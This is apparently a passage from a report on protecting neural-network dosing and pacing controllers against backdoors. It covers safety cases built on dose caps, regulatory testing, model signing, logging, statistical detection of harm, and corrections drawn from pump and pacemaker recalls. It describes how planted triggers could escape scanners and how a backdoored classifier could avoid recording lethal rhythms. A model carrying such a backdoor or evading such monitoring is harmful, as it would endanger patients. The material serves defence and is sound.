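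Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a pump in which a small neural network proposes each dose. A trusted conventional controller calculates its own dose from the same readings, and a cap limits how much insulin the network can give early, as in GlucOS. The manufacturer's main claim is that a backdoor in the network will not cause severe hypoglycaemia in adults who use the pump as intended.

| | Supporting claim | Evidence | Strength of the evidence |
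|---|---|---|---|
| A | The pump runs the network that the manufacturer tested | Signature check, tests on the converted model | Strong if the signing keys are secure |
| B | The network has no backdoor | Training records, comparison with the trusted controller, trigger search | **Weakest** |
| C | The network can never give more than one hour's basal insulin early | Proof of the cap's code, tests with a deliberately malicious network | Strong for the code covered |
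| D | That much early insulin is safe for the intended users | Simulated trials, clinical data, calculations for exercise | Moderate |
| E | Nobody can falsify the readings or settings that the cap uses | Authenticated messages, protected settings, penetration tests | Moderate |

Claim B has the weakest evidence because a search can miss a rare trigger and no record can prove that every contributor was honest. The manufacturer should therefore structure the argument so that the main claim still holds if B is false. Claim C limits what the network can do, D covers what happens within that limit, and E covers the information the limit depends on. A and B make it less likely that the limit will have to stop an attack.

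A reviewer can test this structure by assuming that the network is malicious. In the GlucOS example, the sleeping patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL. Under the same simplified assumptions, giving one hour's basal insulin early lowers it by about 6 mg/dL. If exercise had doubled the effect of insulin, glucose would fall by about 12 mg/dL, to 98, so the main claim holds in both cases.

With GlucOS's three-hour allowance, the same patient's glucose would fall to 54 mg/dL even without exercise. Claim D would then fail, although claim C would be just as well proven. With the smaller allowance, the manufacturer would have to show that the network still provided enough benefit to justify using it.

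Claim E also needs careful wording, because signed messages can stop an outsider from forging readings but can't make a faulty sensor accurate. A falsely high reading would mislead the trusted controller too. Without a second sensor or a fixed ceiling on total insulin, the manufacturer would have to limit the main claim to times when the readings are accurate.

This case covers only the delivery of too much insulin. A complete case would need a similar argument for the pump delivering too little, with evidence that users notice the alarm and can inject insulin themselves. A cap can't supply a shock that a defibrillator fails to give, so its manufacturer would need an independent way to detect lethal rhythms or would have to rely much more on claim B.

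### Are backdoor-specific tests necessary?

A manufacturer could argue that the existing rules are enough. ISO 14971 already requires it to control the risk of overdose, and the patient needs the same protection whether a backdoor or a bug causes one. The FDA's threat model covers suppliers and updates. According to Hogan Lovells, FDA reviewers are also asking about data poisoning without a new rule. Pumps on sale seem to contain few neural networks, so compulsory backdoor scans would add work for many companies that have no suitable model to scan.

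A mandatory scan could also give false confidence. Neural Cleanse was a leading detection method in 2019, but it fails against several newer attacks. If a regulation had required it, manufacturers might still be running it and treating a pass as proof of safety.

The case for specific tests is that the general rules let a manufacturer do a lot of security work without examining the model. It can encrypt every message, list every library and commission an expert penetration test without checking how the model responds to inputs chosen by an attacker. Relying on the FDA's questions is also unsatisfactory, because companies may learn what the agency expects only after they have trained the model. The FDA could be more explicit, since it may add requirements to section 524B by regulation, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

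The two sides disagree less about containment than about detection. A regulator could require one backdoor-specific test that doesn't depend on any scanner. The manufacturer would replace the learned controller with a program designed to do the most harm possible, then show that the rest of the device keeps the simulated patient safe. Venugopalan and colleagues ran a simple version by multiplying every dose by ten. A better test would also include small repeated overdoses, withheld insulin and attacks timed to follow exercise. The test would remain useful as new kinds of trigger appear, because it starts from the point where the attack has already succeeded.

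A fixed pass mark is harder to justify for backdoor detection. A manufacturer with a neural controller could instead report which trigger searches it ran, what kinds of trigger they covered, and how often they found backdoors that testers had planted. Regulators could also stop treating a retrained network as a routine algorithm change. The general rules are probably sufficient for pumps with conventional controllers, if the manufacturer protects any data it uses to tune the controllers.

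## How are approved models protected, monitored and corrected?

A manufacturer can show with near certainty that the model in a pump is the file it released, but this doesn't show the file was free of backdoors. Patients also depend on the manufacturer noticing unexplained harm and correcting the device quickly. Nobody seems to have had to correct a backdoored dosing or pacing model, so the best guide is how companies have corrected other faults in pumps and pacemakers.

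### Tracing a model to its origins

The manufacturer has to start gathering evidence before it trains a model. It should record who supplied each dataset, when it arrived and who has edited it since. If a clinic turns out to have sent false glucose records, engineers can find every model trained on them. They need the same details for everything else used in training, including the random numbers.

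With complete records, a second team can repeat the training on separate computers and compare the finished models. The two files will match exactly only if both computers use the same random numbers and do the arithmetic in the same order. This is hard to arrange for a large network but should be feasible for an 11 Kb one. If the files differ, someone may have interfered with one of the runs. A match makes that unlikely but doesn't rule out poisoned data or a corrupted library, which would have affected both runs equally.

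### What a signature proves

Once the manufacturer has assessed a model, it computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. Every device holds the matching public key. When an update arrives, the device:

1. computes the hash of the file it received
2. uses the public key to check that the manufacturer signed that hash
3. checks that the version number is higher than the installed one
4. installs the file only if both checks succeed

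Step 3 stops an attacker from reinstalling an old model that has a genuine signature and a known weakness.

Secure start-up repeats the signature check whenever the device switches on. A small program in permanent memory checks the main software, which then checks the model. A pump can run for weeks without restarting, so it should also repeat the check while running. The signature should also cover the code that prepares the readings for the model.

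A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the model was free of backdoors when the manufacturer signed it. A stolen key would let an attacker sign a backdoored model that every pump would accept, so the manufacturer should keep the key in dedicated hardware and require more than one person to approve a release.

Companies have made simpler mistakes with updates. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) describes a 2018 warning about the machines clinics used to update Medtronic heart implants. These machines did not verify their private network connection before downloading software. Medtronic responded by blocking them from the download network. A signature on the file itself protects the update even when the connection is insecure.

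Outsiders rarely check such protections. According to Niu and Lam, current guidelines provide no formal way for independent assessors to establish that a product can withstand or recover from an attack. The Diabetes Technology Society, a nonprofit, has written a security standard that allows independent assessment of diabetes devices.

### Reconstructing a suspect dose

Suppose a pump gives 4 units at 3 am and the patient has a seizure. To find out why, an engineer would need:

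- the hash of the model that was running
- the inputs exactly as the network received them, with filled-in readings marked
- the network's proposed dose, the dose after any safety limit, and the amount the pump delivered
- the settings, alarms and anything the user entered

The engineer can then run the same model on the same inputs. If it proposes 4 units again, the fault lies in the model or its inputs. If it proposes 0.1, something else changed the dose. At 400 bytes per decision and 288 decisions a day, a year's log would take up about 42 megabytes, which a phone can easily hold. The pump should regularly copy the log elsewhere in case an intruder alters it.

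A heart implant can't store all of the heart's signal. Sampling it 250 times a second at one byte per sample would produce 21.6 megabytes a day, so implants save short stretches around events that seem important. If a backdoored classifier selected those events, it could label a lethal rhythm as harmless and leave no recording of it. A simple rule that doesn't use the classifier, such as saving the signal whenever the heart rate passes a fixed limit, would preserve some of the evidence.

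### Why harm can look ordinary

People with diabetes can have severe low blood sugar after exercise, alcohol or a misjudged meal, so a doctor has little reason to suspect the pump's software. Pacemaker malfunctions are also hard to recognize. *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices* notes that they are usually not fatal and can cause dizziness or chest pain, which many heart patients have for other reasons.

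A software fault can also look like a mistake by the user. In September 2025, Insulet warned users of the Omnipod 5 iPhone app about a fault in manual entry. According to the FDA recall record, the app could duplicate a digit if someone held down an entry field to magnify it while typing. A user who meant to enter 2 units might enter 22, and an investigator reading the log could easily blame the user.

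Complaints are a poor guide to faults that users can't see. MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2026) lists three problems with the 780G pump. Two stopped insulin and set off an alarm, and led to 119 and 141 complaints. In the third, the pump could silently fail to check an extreme sensor reading against the user's fingerstick result, and nobody had complained. That fault may have been rare, but it would also have been hard for a user to notice.

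### How many events would stand out?

Suppose 10,000 people use a pump and, without any backdoor, every 100 users have 12 episodes a year of severe hypoglycaemia, which is low blood sugar that requires another person's help. This rate, chosen for easy arithmetic, gives 1,200 episodes a year, or 100 a month.

The monthly count would vary by chance, typically by about √100 = 10. Suppose an analyst investigates only counts so high that background events alone would produce them less than once in 400 periods. The table shows how many extra events would raise the count to that level.

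| Events counted | Expected background | Count that stands out | Extra events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, one month | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| All users, one month, with one event in ten reported | 10 reports | 21 reports | About 110 |
| 500 users of one model version, one month | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| All users, one day | 3.3 | 10 | 7 |

If a backdoor caused ten episodes of severe low blood sugar a month, they would be too few to notice in the overall total. They would stand out if all ten happened to the 500 people who had just received a new model, provided that each report included the model version. Releasing an update to a small group first therefore makes a backdoor easier to detect and limits the harm it can do. A backdoor that activated on a set date and hurt ten people at once would also stand out.

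Checking many small groups increases the number of false alarms. An analyst who checked 200 combinations of model version, sensor type and age group each month, with a 1 in 500 chance of a false alarm in each, would get a false alarm about every two and a half months. The calculation also assumes a steady background rate, which a new sensor or a hot summer could change. If an attacker harmed only one person, no count would reveal it, and investigators would have only that person's log.

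Linking events is difficult because the reports are scattered. Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*, collected manufacturers' safety notices from 20 countries for 2014 to 2024. They had to search each national regulator's website separately, and they narrowed 956 results to 121 distinct notices. Of these, 50 carried the code for "no apparent event" because they updated earlier notices. After reading the notices in full, the researchers found 52 underlying problems, 31% of them in software.

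Ren and colleagues also warn that under-reporting, late notices and bursts of reports after media coverage can distort the data. Device logs would be more useful to an analyst looking for a backdoor, but linking them across clinics could conflict with the privacy rules that Abtahi and colleagues describe. A manufacturer could ask users for consent in advance and collect logs under codes instead of names.

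Faults in implants can also take years to appear. *Approach to patients with Assurity® and Endurity® pacemakers*, a German cardiology recommendation, describes a manufacturing defect that had caused 128 reported malfunctions in about 83,000 pacemakers by June 2022. The malfunctions occurred an average of 2.1 years after implantation.

### Responding to a suspected backdoor

The manufacturer should preserve the model and training records before changing anything, as it would after a scanner's warning. It also needs the log and model file from the patient's device, and should copy them before installing any update, which could erase the log. Investigators can then compare the hash of the model on the device with that of the released model. If the hashes differ, someone probably replaced or altered the file after release. If they match, any backdoor was already there when the company signed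 the model, and engineers should examine the data, libraries and people involved in training it.

Patients can't wait for that investigation to finish, and a fault in Tandem's pump software in 2025 shows how a company can switch to simpler treatment in the meantime. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) explains that version 7.9 could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in readings if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. Nothing suggests that anyone planted this fault or that a learned model was involved, but a backdoor could use the same combination of a gap and a high reading as its trigger.

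Tandem began the recall on 27 February and phoned every affected customer the next day, telling them to turn off automatic adjustment and let the pump deliver insulin according to their programmed profile. The fault affected 63 t:slim X2 pumps and, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), 85 Mobi pumps. A company can phone 148 people in a day, but it would struggle to phone every user of a widely used model that quickly. Another Tandem fault that year, which could cause an unexpected automatic dose with one type of sensor, involved 122,958 pumps, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

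Falling back to a programmed profile is safer than stopping the pump. In November, Newsroom America (2026) reported an FDA notice about Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detected blocked tubing and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October.

The company's notice to users would need to tell patients what to turn off and which symptoms require urgent help. Publishing the exact trigger could help someone use it before everyone has the correction, so the company could give those details privately to regulators and to other manufacturers that use the same components.

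The replacement model needs clean data and software, or the backdoor may return. If the company wants to reinstall an older model, it must re-sign that model under a higher version number, because devices reject older versions. Updates can be delivered quickly through an app. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Tandem released an update, which users downloaded through the app, to fix a fault that could shut down its Mobi pumps. The fault affected more than 17,700 devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*.

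An update can introduce a new fault, so the company must also confirm that the correction works. The 141 complaints about the MiniMed 780G came from the update meant to fix its other problems. The update appeared to succeed, but if the user was wearing a particular sensor during installation, a later safety check could permanently disable the pump. MiniMed told those users to restart the sensor even if everything seemed to be working.

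To check that a replacement model has fixed a backdoor, engineers should run the suspect inputs and many variations of them through it, then check the hash of the model installed on each device. They should also watch whether the harm stops. Suppose the backdoor caused ten extra events a month in the group of 500 users, raising the expected count from 5 to 15. If the replacement had not helped, the chance of seeing five or fewer events the next month would be only about 0.3%. But an attacker who read the recall notice might stop sending the trigger, so a low count would not prove that the replacement had fixed the backdoor.

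### The 2017 pacemaker update and the 2019 pump recall

Two older corrections show how different the options are for an implant and a pump. Both dealt with insecure wireless communication, and neither involved a learned model.

| | St. Jude (Abbott) pacemakers, 2017 | Medtronic MiniMed pumps, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number affected in the US | 465,000 devices | About 4,000 patients |
| What an attacker nearby could do | Change the pacing or drain the battery | Change the settings or stop insulin |
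| Correction | Firmware update at a clinic | Replacement pump |
| Known harm when announced | None | None |

The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explains that Medtronic could not update the affected pumps, so patients had to switch to other models. The American Hospital Association (2019) puts the number of patients affected at an estimated 4,000. The FDA advised patients waiting for a replacement to keep the pump under their control, keep its serial number private and cancel any dose they had not intended.

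Replacing a pump is medically simple, but the manufacturer has to find the people who use it. In October 2021, Medtronic expanded a related recall of remote controllers to notify people it believed might still be using pumps from the same families, according to the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps*.

The pacemakers could accept new firmware. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, states that an outside security firm had verified the fix. The update took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the device paced at a fixed 67 beats a minute. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) gave failure rates from the company's earlier updates. Applied to all 465,000 devices,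 they would mean:

- Incomplete update, with the old firmware reloaded: 0.161%, or about 749 devices
- Loss of programmed settings: 0.023%, or about 107 devices
- Complete loss of function: 0.003%, or about 14 devices

The FDA therefore asked doctors to weigh the update for each patient and recommended against removing pacemakers as a precaution. For patients who depended on pacing, it suggested doing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing. It also asked doctors to save the settings and diagnostic data before the update and to check afterwards that the device had left backup mode.

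Incomplete updates were more common than predicted. Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018) reports that about 0.62% of devices had an incomplete update and stayed in backup pacing. Technical staff resolved every case. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that doctors had updated about 406,000 Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide by September 2019. Complications of any kind followed 0.032% of updates, and 0.004%, or about 16 devices, needed further surgery. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the update was safe for nearly everyone.

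Two years after the pacemaker update began, only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had received the new firmware. A backdoor in the old firmware would still have been in most patients' devices.

Defibrillators can't deliver shocks during the update, so Abbott's equipment won't start it if it detects a fast heart rate, since the patient may be about to need treatment. In a few defibrillators that already had a hardware fault, the update could leave the device stuck in backup mode, and surgeons had to remove some of these devices.

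Switching off an implant with a suspected backdoor could be fatal for a patient who depends on it, surgery to replace it can cause infection or damage the leads, and a firmware update can fail. A doctor would have to weigh these risks against the chance that the trigger would occur before the next visit. A conventional algorithm already stored in the implant would be a better option. The doctor could switch from the learned model to this algorithm through an ordinary settings change, and delay the firmware update until staff were ready to deal with a failure. The manufacturer would have to include and test this option before the first patient received the device.
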